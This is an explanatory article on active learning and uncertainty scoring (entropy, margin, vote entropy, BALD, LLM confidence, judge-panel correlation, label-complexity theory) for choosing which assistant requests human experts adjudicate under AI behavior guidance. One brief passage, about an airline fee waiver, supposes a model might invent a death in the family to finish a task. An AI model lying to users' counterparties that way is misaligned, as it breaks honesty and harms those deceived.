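# Uncertainty Sampling and Active Learning for Choosing Cases for Human Adjudication

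## What it means to choose cases for human adjudication

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which the learning system chooses the cases that people label next. A label is the verdict recorded for a case, such as "comply" or "refuse". The method suits work where unlabeled cases are plentiful and expert judgment is scarce. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) gives the example of speech recognition, where a trained linguist can take nearly seven hours to mark the individual sounds in one minute of speech. The best-known selection rules are uncertainty sampling, which picks the cases on which one model is least sure of the label, and query-by-committee, which picks the cases on which several models disagree most.

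People who write rules for AI systems face the same shortage. Suppose a team has drafted a rule that an AI assistant should use personal information it retains from earlier conversations where this helps the user, but should not pass it to outsiders without the user's agreement. The team has 100,000 real requests in which the assistant had such information. Its experts adjudicate requests by deciding what the guidance requires in each case. They have time for only 200, so somebody has to choose which ones they see.

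### Behavior guidance and its worked cases

The draft rule would be part of the team's behavior guidance, a written document that sets out how an AI system should act. Such documents contain rules and often worked examples, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish prominent ones.

OpenAI's Model Spec gives each rule an authority level, which determines which instruction takes priority when two conflict. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list the levels in order as root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override a root-level rule in conversation. A user can waive a user-level rule by asking explicitly, and even hints in the context can override a guideline, such as a default tone. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI regrouped the rules under five values, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* listed as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization,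 honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explained that the change was made because models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address.

Anthropic's *Claude’s constitution* (January 2026) is the final authority on what the company wants its Claude models to be, and Anthropic aims to keep its other guidance and its training consistent with it. The company also uses the document directly in training, according to Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*. Anthropic wrote the constitution mainly for Claude to read, whereas OpenAI wrote its Model Spec mainly for humans. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi also contrasted OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. A verdict on a single case probably fits more easily into a document of rules, as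 an example under the relevant rule. In a document about character, it is more likely to prompt a fuller explanation of reasons.

One example in the October 2026 Model Spec, which thezvi reproduced, clearly falls under the imaginary team's draft rule. A user asks the assistant to order chicken pad thai from somewhere nearby for under $20. The user has never mentioned an allergy to the assistant, but the available context includes an old order confirmation in which they told another restaurant about a severe peanut allergy. In the answer OpenAI marks as good, the assistant finds a restaurant, mentions the allergy before ordering, and asks whether to add a note. OpenAI marks two answers as bad. In one, the assistant places the order and ignores the allergy. In the other, it adds the allergy note without asking, which OpenAI counts as a breach of contextual integrity, the norm that information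 given in one setting should not be shared in another where it does not belong. If the team used the labels "leave out", "ask first" and "pass on", this case would get "ask first".

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the Model Spec to a written constitution that needs case law, because no drafter can foresee every situation. But courts work from a fairly stable text, while OpenAI's release notes record revisions in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026, before a reorganization in October 2026. The August revision clarified how assistants should handle false premises and removed guidance written for older models. Someone has to identify stored verdicts that relied on removed text, because they have lost their basis.

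### The active learning loop

Applied to the team's problem, active learning runs as a cycle.

1. The team assembles a pool, the collection of unjudged cases. Here it is the 100,000 requests. Experts also judge a small starting set, so that a first model has something to learn from.
2. A model, or a committee of models, predicts a label for every request in the pool. A formula turns those predictions into a score for how doubtful each request is.
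3. The team selects the requests with the highest scores, say 20.
4. Experts adjudicate those 20 and record their verdicts, ideally with reasons.
5. The team updates. It may retrain a classifier on the enlarged set of labels, or rewrite the rule and give the new text to the models.
6. The updated models score the remaining requests afresh, and the cycle repeats. Ten rounds of 20 use up the experts' time.

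In the standard update step that Settles described, each new label joins the old ones and training proceeds as usual, because the right answer to an old case never changes. That assumption can fail when a team rewrites its rule. If round four leads the team to require a question before any health information leaves the conversation, some "pass on" verdicts from round one are now wrong, and the team must find and correct them before it trains anything on them.

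Settles distinguished pool-based selection, in which the system chooses from a fixed set of cases, from stream-based selection, in which it decides on each case as it arrives, and query synthesis, in which it invents cases. When Lang and Baum tried query synthesis on handwriting in 1992, many of the generated images showed no recognizable character, so people could not label them. A language model asked to write hard requests will produce readable text, but it may describe situations that no user would ever bring, and experts would then spend time on those instead of real cases.

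Random selection skips the scoring, and the experts judge 200 requests drawn by chance. Settles illustrated the weakness of this method with 400 artificial points in two clouds, one for each label. The ideal decision boundary, the line between cases that a model or a policy treats differently, ran midway between the clouds. Most of the 30 points drawn at random were far from that line, where the labels were easy to guess and did little to locate it. Uncertainty sampling instead selected the points closest to the model's current line.

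Suppose that 100 of the team's 100,000 requests involve a third person's medical history, and that the draft rule fails on all of them. A random draw of 200 requests has only about an 18 percent chance of including at least one. A scoring rule will put all 100 at the top of the list if the models' predictions on them are uncertain, but at the bottom if the predictions are confident and wrong.

Random selection lets a team estimate how often the draft rule fails across the whole pool. If experts find that the rule fails on 20 of 200 randomly chosen requests, the team can estimate a failure rate of 10 percent, give or take about four percentage points. The team cannot make the same estimate from 200 requests chosen for their uncertainty, because those requests differ from the pool they came from. This difference is called sampling bias. A team can therefore reserve part of its budget for a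 random audit sample, a set of cases drawn by chance regardless of uncertainty, to check what the selection rule misses.

### Three senses of uncertainty

Writers use "uncertainty" for three different situations, and a selection rule that detects one may miss the others.

A single model may be unsure which label to choose, giving "leave out", "ask first" and "pass on" probabilities of 36, 33 and 31 percent, for example. Uncertainty can also show up when a model's scores vary as it grades the same response repeatedly. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) uses an automated grader that scores each response five times for compliance with the Model Spec, on a scale from 1 to 7, and takes the median as the grade. A team looking for cases to adjudicate could use the spread instead, and send a response with scores of 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 to an expert.

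Several models may disagree about a case even though each is confident. Settles explained that, in the classical setting, if two models of the same type fit every label collected so far but give different answers on a new case, the existing labels have not settled that case. Disagreement within a committee of language models from different companies is weaker evidence that the labels leave a case unsettled. Those models may disagree because their makers trained them toward different policies, which would not indicate a gap in the team's labels or its rule.

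People may also disagree. Two experts can read the same rule and the same request and reach different verdicts, or the public may want something different from what the drafters want. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed more than 1,000 people about how models should behave and compared their answers with its Model Spec to find such differences.

Even in ordinary cases, a model's uncertainty may not match disagreement among people. A request in a mixture of Tagalog and English may leave a model's probabilities nearly even, while a bilingual expert settles it in seconds. In another case, a user asks the assistant to book a table for six, and an old message in the context shows that one guest has recently stopped drinking. Thoughtful people could disagree about whether the assistant should ask the restaurant for a table away from the bar, if it need not give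 the reason. Yet five models that learned from much the same text might all give the same answer with high confidence, in which case neither uncertainty sampling nor query-by-committee would select the request.

The remedy for uncertainty about a case depends on its source. More labels or a clearer rule would remove reducible (epistemic) uncertainty. Inherent ambiguity, or aleatoric uncertainty, remains because the case is unclear or informed people differ about it. Disagreement among experts can be of either kind. Experts who disagree because the draft rule never defines "outsiders" may agree once a definition is added, but if they disagree about how much privacy a friend's sobriety deserves, new wording can only reflect one side's view. A high uncertainty score does not distinguish these situations, and it can also come from a garbled request that nobody could answer. Researchers call the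 habit of using labels on such requests outlier chasing.

Guo and Wolfe made a related distinction when they built their test set of 596 prompts, each with a short rubric for what counts as compliance. They checked the rubrics against human labels on invented responses. When the two conflicted, reviewers looked for an error in the rubric, the automated grader's reading of it, or the human label, and only the first kind of error calls for rewording the rubric.

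### Three uses of a verdict

Once the experts have ruled on a request, the team can do several things with the ruling, and each use favors different cases.

Human adjudication can provide labels to train a classifier, which then predicts labels for the requests that no expert will ever read. A case is valuable for this purpose if its label corrects many other predictions. Training uses the experts' labels but not their reasons. Twenty similar cases may improve the classifier, even if a human reader would have understood after one.

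The team can also revise the rule. For this purpose, a case is valuable if it exposes a gap, a contradiction or a result that nobody wants, and the reasons for a label matter more than the label itself. A single case can be enough to justify a revision. A twentieth example of the same gap shows that the gap is common but adds almost nothing to the text of the rule. OpenAI says it regularly revises its Model Spec in response to public feedback, changes in company policy, new products, and ambiguities that lead reasonable readers to different behavior. These are sources of problem cases, but OpenAI does not describe a scoring rule for choosing among the cases.

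Finally, a verdict can serve as a published example, like the pad thai order. OpenAI keeps such examples few, often places them "near an important decision boundary", and tries to avoid extraneous ambiguity so that readers can see the central conflict and how to resolve it. Meeting both aims is hard, because the case must be difficult and its answer clear. thezvi complained that many of the new examples in the October 2026 version don't do this because several considerations all point to the same answer, so a reader learns little about what to do when they conflict. He also thought the pad thai case was poorly chosen, since the dish normally comes with crushed peanuts and few people with the allergy would order it.

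The complaint is reasonable, but an answer that is obvious to people may still be worth publishing if models get it wrong. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a case in which a user tells the assistant to get a $150 ticket-change fee cancelled by any means, and the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travelers. The assistant may not invent a death in the family. Few readers would dispute that, so the example is worth including only if a model might lie to finish the task.

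So a case can be useful for one purpose and useless for another. The Tagalog-English request may improve a classifier without teaching a rule-writer anything. Experts split evenly on the table for six, which makes its label unreliable for training a classifier but gives the drafters their best evidence that the rule is incomplete. It would be a poor published example until they resolved it. "Boundary" also has two meanings here. Uncertainty sampling finds cases near the current model's boundary, while OpenAI wants examples near the policy's boundary, and the two can be far apart when the model is weak.

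Most research on active learning has measured only classifier training. Settles described the usual test, a learning curve, which plots accuracy or a similar measure against the number of labels. A selection method is considered better than random selection if its curve is higher for most or all of its length. The curve does not measure whether a rule became clearer or whether a reader learned anything from an example.

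### Kinds of evidence

Six kinds of evidence bear on whether these selection rules help people who write guidance, but only some of it directly concerns written rules. Mathematical theorems establish how many labels a learner needs under stated assumptions. They can show that large savings in labels are possible or impossible, but not that a team's pool of requests meets the assumptions. Replay experiments start with a fully labeled dataset, hide the labels, and reveal each one only when the selection rule picks its case. Researchers can then easily compare many rules with random selection, but the method assumes that the stored labels are correct and that every verdict is equally easy to obtain. Studies of the people who do the judging can test both assumptions.

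Experiments with written guidance come closest to the team's problem. Researchers add adjudicated cases or clearer definitions to a prompt or a codebook (written instructions that define labels and how to apply them), then measure whether models or people apply the labels better. To credit active learning with an improvement, they also need a comparison group whose cases were drawn at random. In tests of published AI specifications, researchers give the same requests to several models and examine where the responses diverge. These tests can locate passages that need attention, but they don't repair them. Reports from moderation systems in use show whether an organization can keep the cycle going with real traffic and reviewers. These reports usually lack a comparison with a similar system that chose its cases at random, so readers can't tell how much of the result came from the selection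 rule.

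## How uncertainty and disagreement are scored

In the second step of the active learning cycle, a formula turns the models' predictions into a score for each request. The formula determines which requests the experts see, and the common formulas rank requests differently when there are three or more possible labels.

### Scores from one model

Lewis and Gale (1994) named uncertainty sampling in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*. They were sorting newswire headlines into categories that each covered fewer than 1 headline in 200. Their classifier estimated the probability that a headline belonged to a category, and they selected the headlines with estimates closest to 0.5. They took half of each batch from just above 0.5 and half from just below it, which usually stopped copies of one headline from filling the batch.

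With only two labels, cases can be ranked by how close their predicted probabilities are to 0.5. For three or more labels, Settles described three formulas. In these, P(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to label y for case x, and y₁ and y₂ are the most probable and second most probable labels.

- Least confidence = 1 − P(y₁ | x). The case with the highest value goes to the experts first.
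- Margin = P(y₁ | x) − P(y₂ | x). The case with the lowest value goes first, because a small margin means that the model barely separates its two leading labels.
- Entropy = −Σ P(y | x) log₂ P(y | x), summed over all the labels. The case with the highest value goes first. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability. With three labels it peaks at 1.58 bits, when each has a probability of one third.

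Suppose the imaginary team's model scores two requests. One user wants an email to a landlord about a broken heater, and an old conversation shows that the user is pregnant. The model assigns 50 percent to "ask first", 49 percent to "leave out" and 1 percent to "pass on". Another user wants to join a gym, and the context mentions an old knee injury. For this request, the model assigns 60 percent to "ask first" and 20 percent to each of the other labels. Least confidence is 0.50 for the landlord email and 0.40 for the gym, and the margins are 0.01 and 0.40, so both formulas rank the landlord email first. Entropy ranks the gym first, at 1.37 bits against 1.07, because all three labels have a substantial probability there.

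Settles suggested entropy for people who want accurate probabilities, and margin or least confidence for people who want fewer wrong labels. In the comparisons available to him in 2010, no measure was consistently best.

All three formulas have weaknesses when they rely on one model. Lewis and Gale warned that a single classifier underestimates the true uncertainty and may not represent the other classifiers that would fit the same labels. *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (Argamon-Engelson and Dagan, 2011) illustrates a different problem with a coin that lands heads 55 percent of the time. A fully trained classifier always predicts heads and is wrong on 45 percent of flips. Its estimated probability of heads stays near 0.5 however many flips it learns from, so uncertainty sampling would keep requesting labels for more flips even though they could not improve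 the prediction.

### Scores from a committee

Query-by-committee began as a way to rule out wrong hypotheses quickly. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, in *Query by Committee* (1992), considered a learner searching for a rule that fits every label exactly. Many rules fit the labels collected so far. Their algorithm picks a committee of several such rules at random, then asks for the label of a case on which half the committee answers yes and half answers no. With a large committee, either answer eliminates about half of the remaining rules. In their simplest example, the learner has to find a number between 0 and 1 and is told only "higher" or "lower", so the best guess is always the midpoint of the remaining range.

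This argument assumes that the labels contain no errors and that the learner can represent the true rule. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan adapted the idea to classifiers that output probabilities, for which labels make some models less plausible but rarely rule one out. They drew committee members at random, favoring models that fitted the labels better. The members therefore differ widely where labels are few and converge as labels accumulate.

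To measure disagreement, they counted votes. If k members vote and V(y) of them choose label y, then

vote entropy = −Σ (V(y)/k) log₂ (V(y)/k)

This is the ordinary entropy formula with vote shares in place of probabilities. Engelson and Dagan, in *Minimizing Manual Annotation Cost In Supervised Training From Corpora*, divided the result by the logarithm of k to adjust the scale for committee size. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, where they used six language models to find problems in a codebook.

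Six votes can split among the team's three labels in seven patterns. For each pattern, the table gives the vote entropy divided by log₂ 6, along with the least confidence and margin calculated from the vote shares.

| Votes | Least confidence | Margin | Vote entropy ÷ log₂ 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-0-0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 5-1-0 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 4-2-0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 3-3-0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
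| 4-1-1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 3-2-1 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| 2-2-2 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.61 |

Vote entropy ranks a 4-1-1 split among six judges above a 3-3 split, even though four judges agree in the first case. Margin reverses that order because the 3-3 split is a tie.

A team that ranks by vote entropy would therefore send its experts the requests whose votes scatter across all three labels. Some of these will expose situations the rule doesn't cover. Others will be garbled requests, or ordinary requests on which two weak judges made unrelated mistakes. A team that ranks by margin would send the even splits. If three judges choose "ask first", three choose "pass on" and none chooses "leave out", the experts only have to decide whether this kind of disclosure needs the user's permission. That seems more useful to someone trying to settle one boundary in a rule. But margin gives 3-3-0 and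 2-2-2 the same score, so a team that wants to treat them differently has to use entropy as well.

Because there are only seven possible scores, thousands of requests in a pool of 100,000 will probably tie. A random draw among the tied requests is safer than taking whichever come first in the file. The scale also matters if the team selects every request above a fixed threshold instead of the top 20. With six judges and three labels, no request can score above 0.61, so a threshold of 0.7 would select nothing. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan avoided this problem by dividing the entropy by the logarithm of the number of judges or the number of labels, whichever is smaller. A 2-2-2 split then scores 1, and the ranking stays the same. When judges give numerical grades instead of labels, the spread of the grades can replace vote entropy, as it does in some tests of AI specifications.

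Votes also discard how sure each judge was. Suppose that three judges give "ask first" 51 percent and three give it 49 percent, with the rest going to "leave out". The vote is 3-3, although the judges hardly differ. Settles credited McCallum and Nigam (1998), in *Employing EM and Pool-Based Active Learning for Text Classification*, with a measure that keeps the probabilities. It averages the judges' probabilities into a consensus, P_C, and calculates how far each judge's probabilities, P_j, lie from it:

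D(P_j ‖ P_C) = Σ P_j(y | x) log₂ [P_j(y | x) / P_C(y | x)]

This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and a case's score is the average divergence over all the judges. In the 51-49 example, the score is about 0.0003 bits. If the same judges gave 95 and 5 percent instead, the vote would still be 3-3, but the score would be 0.71 bits.

### Reducible uncertainty and inherent ambiguity

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, arrived at a closely related score from a different direction. They wanted the label that would most reduce uncertainty about a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions. Calculating this directly means updating the model for every candidate case and every verdict the experts might give. With 100,000 requests and three labels, that is 300,000 updates for each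 selection. However, the information that a label carries about the parameters is equal to the information that the parameters carry about the label. This quantity is called mutual information, and it needs only the predictions:

mutual information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

Houlsby and colleagues named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. The score is the entropy of the models' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. The first term measures the total uncertainty about the label. The second measures the uncertainty that would remain even if the team knew which model was right.

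Two requests show the effect, each with four judges and only two plausible labels. In the first, a user asks the assistant to book a tooth extraction, and the context contains an old message about possibly starting blood thinners. All four judges give "ask first" 50 percent and "pass on" 50 percent. In the second, the landlord email, two judges give "ask first" 95 percent and two give it 5 percent, with the remainder on "leave out". The average prediction in both cases is 50 percent for each label, which has an entropy of 1 bit, so a score based only on the average cannot distinguish them.

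For the tooth extraction, each judge's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0. For the landlord email, each judge's own entropy is only 0.29 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.71 bits. This matches the average divergence from the consensus in the earlier example, because the two formulas are algebraically identical when every judge has equal weight.

If the four judges are equally plausible given the labels so far, a verdict on the landlord email would be strong evidence against two of them, so disagreement among confident judges may point to reducible uncertainty. A verdict on the tooth extraction would fit all four judges equally well, so it could not help the team choose between them. Houlsby and colleagues noted that an older method, which leaves out the subtraction, can keep querying cases near the decision boundary or in regions where the labels are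 noisy. The coin that lands heads 55 percent of the time is an example of such noise.

But high mutual information does not prove that more labels would help. If the judges come from different companies, the 0.71 bits on the landlord email could reflect their makers' different policies on health information. Informed people could also split the same way the judges do, with some thinking that a landlord will act faster for a pregnant tenant and others that the assistant should not mention the pregnancy at all. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) describes areas of high disagreement as either underrepresented or ambiguous in the current training set, which leaves the cause open.

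The calculation assumes that each judge's confidence is well calibrated. If the judges who give 95 and 5 percent are overconfident and should give 60 and 40, the mutual information falls from 0.71 to 0.03 bits.

A case can also score zero without being inherently ambiguous. Adding one sentence to the draft rule, telling the assistant to ask whenever health information may be out of date, would settle the tooth extraction case. Mutual information measures what a fixed set of models could learn from labels, but the team can also rewrite the rule. A team that used only this score could therefore miss gaps in the rule that leave every judge equally unsure.

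### Obtaining scores from language models

Many classifiers output a probability for each label, but a chat model normally outputs text. The team can get a confidence score from token probabilities, the model's stated confidence, repeated answers, or a panel of different models.

Such scores can be judged on two separate standards, calibration and ranking. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A common measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random scores 50 percent.

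A team can find the 20 requests on which one model is least confident as long as the model's confidence scores rank the requests correctly. If every score were 20 percentage points too high, the same 20 requests would still rank lowest. Mutual information and fixed thresholds also need good calibration, because they depend on the actual value of each probability.

#### Token probabilities

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculate a probability for every possible next token. If the provider shares these numbers, the team can ask for a label and read off the probabilities of the three options. In a variant called P(True), the team shows the model a question and the model's own answer, then asks whether the answer is true or false. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) defines the confidence as the probability of the token for "true".

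*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) calculates a confidence score from the probabilities of the ten digits that could follow the decimal point in the model's stated confidence. Each digit counts as the middle of its range, so 9 stands for 0.95 and 8 for 0.85, and the score is the average of these values weighted by probability. If 9 has a probability of 60 percent and 8 has 40 percent, the score is 0.91. This gives a finer ranking than the written figure, which would often be the same for many requests. Additional calibration training raised AUROC from 83.6 to 87.7 percent on questions similar to the training material. On unfamiliar questions, it reduced the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, from 31.2 to 22.8.

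These are useful gains, but a team that uses a commercial model may be unable to retrain it or see its token probabilities.

#### Stated confidence

Any chat model can be asked to state its confidence from 0 to 100, but researchers have repeatedly found the answers too high. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work and notes that models are systematically overconfident, that the wording of the prompt has large effects, and that no way of asking is best everywhere. It also cites a more favorable 2023 result, in which stated confidence outperformed token probabilities in some models trained to follow instructions. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, adds that reinforcement learning, now a standard part of training advanced models, can make calibration worse.

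For selecting cases, the worse problem is that many answers can have the same score. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they were right. Larger models may do better. But if a model states 95 percent confidence or more on 90,000 of the team's 100,000 requests, its stated confidence barely helps rank those 90,000.

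#### Repeated answers

The team can also give one model the same request ten times, with some randomness in how it generates answers, and count how often it returns each label. If it returns "ask first" seven times and "pass on" three times, the vote shares are 70 and 30 percent, and these go into the same formulas as before.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares agreement among repeated answers with stated confidence and P(True). It tested gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on 50 difficult science questions from the GPQA benchmark. Agreement had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). However, stated confidence did better on a measure closer to the team's purpose, which is the average error rate as the model answers more of the questions, starting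 with those it is most confident about. Stated confidence scored 0.30 on this measure, against 0.44 for agreement. With only 50 questions, all of these differences fell within wide margins of error.

Every method did badly in the same comparison on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The researchers could extract a stated confidence in only 3 of 50 cases, and it averaged 92 percent even though the model got almost nothing right. They concluded that no signal was reliable enough on its own to decide whether a model should decline to answer.

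Combining repetition with stated confidence did not remove the calibration problem either. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* also tested a method that takes the most common of several answers and averages the confidence stated in the runs that gave it. Before the additional training, its expected calibration error was 17.6 points on questions similar to the training material and 30.5 points on unfamiliar ones. Training reduced these errors to 9.7 and 18.2 points. A team's draft rule is likely to be unfamiliar material, so the figures for unfamiliar questions are probably more relevant.

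The same incidental factors can also affect repeated answers. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) examines why a model gets certain questions right or wrong together. A model's knowledge stays fixed between runs, so it cannot explain why a model answers two questions correctly on one run and gets both wrong on another. The paper points to shared random seeds, shared prompts and a preference for particular answer letters. A team can reduce these effects by using fresh seeds and changing the order of the labels.

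#### Panels of different models

Asking a model the same question repeatedly cannot reveal an error that it makes every time. If a model chooses "pass on" in all ten runs and the right label is "ask first", the entropy is zero and the request goes to the bottom of the list. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) identifies these confident errors as the main weakness of repeated answers. It proposes collecting answers from a small panel of openly available models of similar size and measuring how much their meanings differ. The paper reports that this disagreement reliably identified confident but wrong answers. Its total score combines disagreement between models with variation within each model.

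This is good evidence for using several different models, provided that at least one of them avoids the shared mistake.

Most of these calibration results come from questions with a known correct answer. A verdict under a draft rule depends on what the experts decide, and a model that is well calibrated on science questions may be poorly calibrated on these verdicts. The team can check this with its random audit sample by comparing each model's confidence with how often its label matched the experts'.

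### Why copies of one model make a weak committee

Running one model six times is cheaper and simpler than using six different models, but it does not create a committee in the original sense. If a model gives "ask first" and "pass on" 50 percent each, six runs will split 3-3 about 31 percent of the time, and another six runs on the same request may split 4-2 or 5-1. The vote entropy of a 3-3 split is 0.39 whether the votes came from six runs of one model or from six different models. But the runs all have the same underlying probabilities, so their mutual information is zero and their votes are only a noisy measurement of one model's uncertainty.

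The members of Argamon-Engelson and Dagan's committee converge as labels accumulate, but copies of a language model with fixed weights will keep varying in the same way unless the team adds the new verdicts or a revised rule to the prompt. A team could give each copy a different random selection of past verdicts, so that the copies would differ where the conclusion depends on which verdicts they see. This resembles bagging, an older method that trains each committee member on a different random sample of the labels. But every copy would still have the blind spots from its original training.

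Different models share many errors too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth, using the formula

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, r is 0 and nine judges count as nine. If the judges always make the same errors, r is 1 and nine judges count as one. The measured correlation was 0.391, which made the nine judges worth only 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges would help very little, because even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.56.

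*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better figure for ten openly available models, which were worth 3.51 independent judges. A unanimous vote was therefore much weaker evidence than it appeared. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Model family made a noticeable difference on one dataset, UltraFeedback, but the ten judges there were still worth only 3.36 independent judges.

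Even so, using different models is better than giving one model different instructions. He and colleagues chose models from several providers after finding that agreement depended more on the underlying model than on the expert persona in its prompt. A team can also use its own starting set of labels to estimate how correlated the judges' errors are, then replace a judge that nearly always makes the same mistakes as another.

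A committee built this way will miss some confident errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1 percent of the test set. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. About half of the wrong labels on those items came from judges choosing "contradiction" too often. When all nine judges choose the same wrong label, they show no disagreement, so an expert would see the item only through a random audit sample or some other source of cases.

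## What learning theory proves about querying near the boundary

Uncertainty sampling and query-by-committee are based on the assumption that some labels are much more useful than others. Learning theorists test this assumption by counting the labels a method requests before it reaches a given accuracy, a number they call its label complexity. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) uses this measure to compare active learning with learning from random labels. Active learning needs far fewer labels when the rule is simple and the labels are perfect. The reduction is much smaller when experts disagree, and some methods that query near the boundary never find the best rule.

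### One threshold and perfect labels

Suppose the imaginary team has reduced part of its draft rule to a single cutoff: the assistant may pass on stored health information newer than the cutoff, but must ask first if the information is older. The team doesn't know which cutoff its experts would accept, so it draws 100 requests at random and sorts them from newest to oldest information. The correct labels must then change from "pass on" to "ask first" at a single point, which can fall in 101 places, including before the first request or after the last.

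The experts first judge a request in the middle. If they answer "ask first", every older request has the same label, so the change must lie in the newer half. They then judge the request in the middle of that half. Each verdict halves the number of places where the change could be, and because 2⁷ is 128, seven verdicts are always enough to find it. The resulting cutoff will be wrong on about 1 percent of future requests.

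After n random labels, the cutoff can lie anywhere between the oldest "pass on" and the newest "ask first", a gap that contains roughly 2/n of all requests. Getting the error down to 1 percent therefore takes on the order of 100 random labels. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives the general comparison as about 1/e random labels against log₂(1/e) chosen ones, where e is the permitted error. A task that needs a million random labels would need about 20 chosen ones. An illustration in MIT's *Growing or Compressing Datasets* compares about 6 chosen labels with nearly 100 random ones, which is similar to the team's example.

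Query-by-committee extends this saving to some rules with more than one adjustable number. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, analyzed a committee of two, drawn afresh for each case from the version space, the set of rules that fit every label so far. Their algorithm goes through unlabeled cases in random order and stops after the two rules have agreed on enough cases in a row. Their theorem applies if every query is expected to yield more than g bits of information about the right rule. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the final error is below e and the number of labels is below

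10(d + 1)/g × ln(4m/δ)

The limit on the number of unlabeled cases the algorithm examines, m, grows roughly in proportion to 1/e. The VC dimension, d, is the largest number of cases that the candidate rules can label in every possible combination. A single cutoff has a VC dimension of 1, and each query yields about 0.84 bits of information. For 1 percent error with 95 percent confidence, the formula gives nearly 500 labels, far more than the seven that binary search needs, because the bound is loose. Reducing the error to 0.1 percent raises the bound only to about 550 labels, while random sampling would need ten times as many labels as it did at 1 percent.

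One of the candidate rules must label every case correctly, as in the original version of query-by-committee. The learner must know in advance how probable each candidate is and be able to draw from those that remain. The unlabeled cases must come at random from the same source as future cases. Someone must also prove that the queries will keep yielding information, which Freund and colleagues did for perceptrons (classifiers that separate two labels with a flat boundary) under certain conditions.

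High information gain alone does not guarantee a low error. In one of their examples, a learner has to find two independent cutoffs, which for the team could be one for health information and one for financial information. A query in the middle of either range halves the set of remaining rules, so both kinds of query are equally informative. If the learner always asks about health, it will soon know that cutoff to the day but nothing about the financial one. Query-by-committee avoids this problem because it filters real requests as they arrive. Once the health cutoff is nearly settled, the two rules disagree almost entirely on financial requests.

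For some rules, choosing which cases to label does not greatly reduce the number of labels needed, even if every label is correct. *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024) cites a 2004 proof by Dasgupta that this happens for some flat boundaries. For example, suppose the assistant may pass information on in all but one type of request, and any of 1,000 types could be the exception. Each "pass on" verdict rules out one type instead of half of those remaining, so the experts would need about 500 verdicts on average to find the exception.

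### When the best rule still disagrees with some labels

Theorists use "noise" for any mismatch between the labels and the best available rule, whether an expert made a slip, the experts disagree, or the rule is too simple. Let v be the error rate of the best rule in the set, and let e now be the error beyond v that the team will accept. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, proved that on some pools every active method needs on the order of d × v²/e² labels. This strengthened Kääriäinen's 2006 bound of v²/e². The corresponding bound for labeling randomly chosen cases is d × v/e².

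The ratio between the two bounds is v. If the best rule errs on 10 percent of cases, active learning can reduce the number of labels by a factor of about ten, but the saving is no longer exponential. The table shows the sizes for an excess error of 1 percent and a VC dimension of 1, omitting constants.

| Error of the best rule (v) | Random labels | Chosen labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 7 |
| 5% | 500 | 25 |
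| 10% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 25% | 2,500 | 625 |

Without noise, reducing the permitted error from 1 percent to 0.1 percent raises the number of chosen labels from 7 to 10. With noise, the same reduction in excess error multiplies the numbers in both columns by 100.

In the pool that Beygelzimer and colleagues constructed for their proof, most cases are identical and have an obvious label. The others fall into types on which the verdicts are almost evenly split. With v at 10 percent and e at 1 percent, these contested types make up 24 percent of the pool, and the more common verdict on each appears about 58 percent of the time. An active learner saves labels by skipping the obvious cases. But because 58 percent is close to 50, it still needs about 95 verdicts on each contested type for the majority in the sample to have a 95 percent chance of being the true majority.

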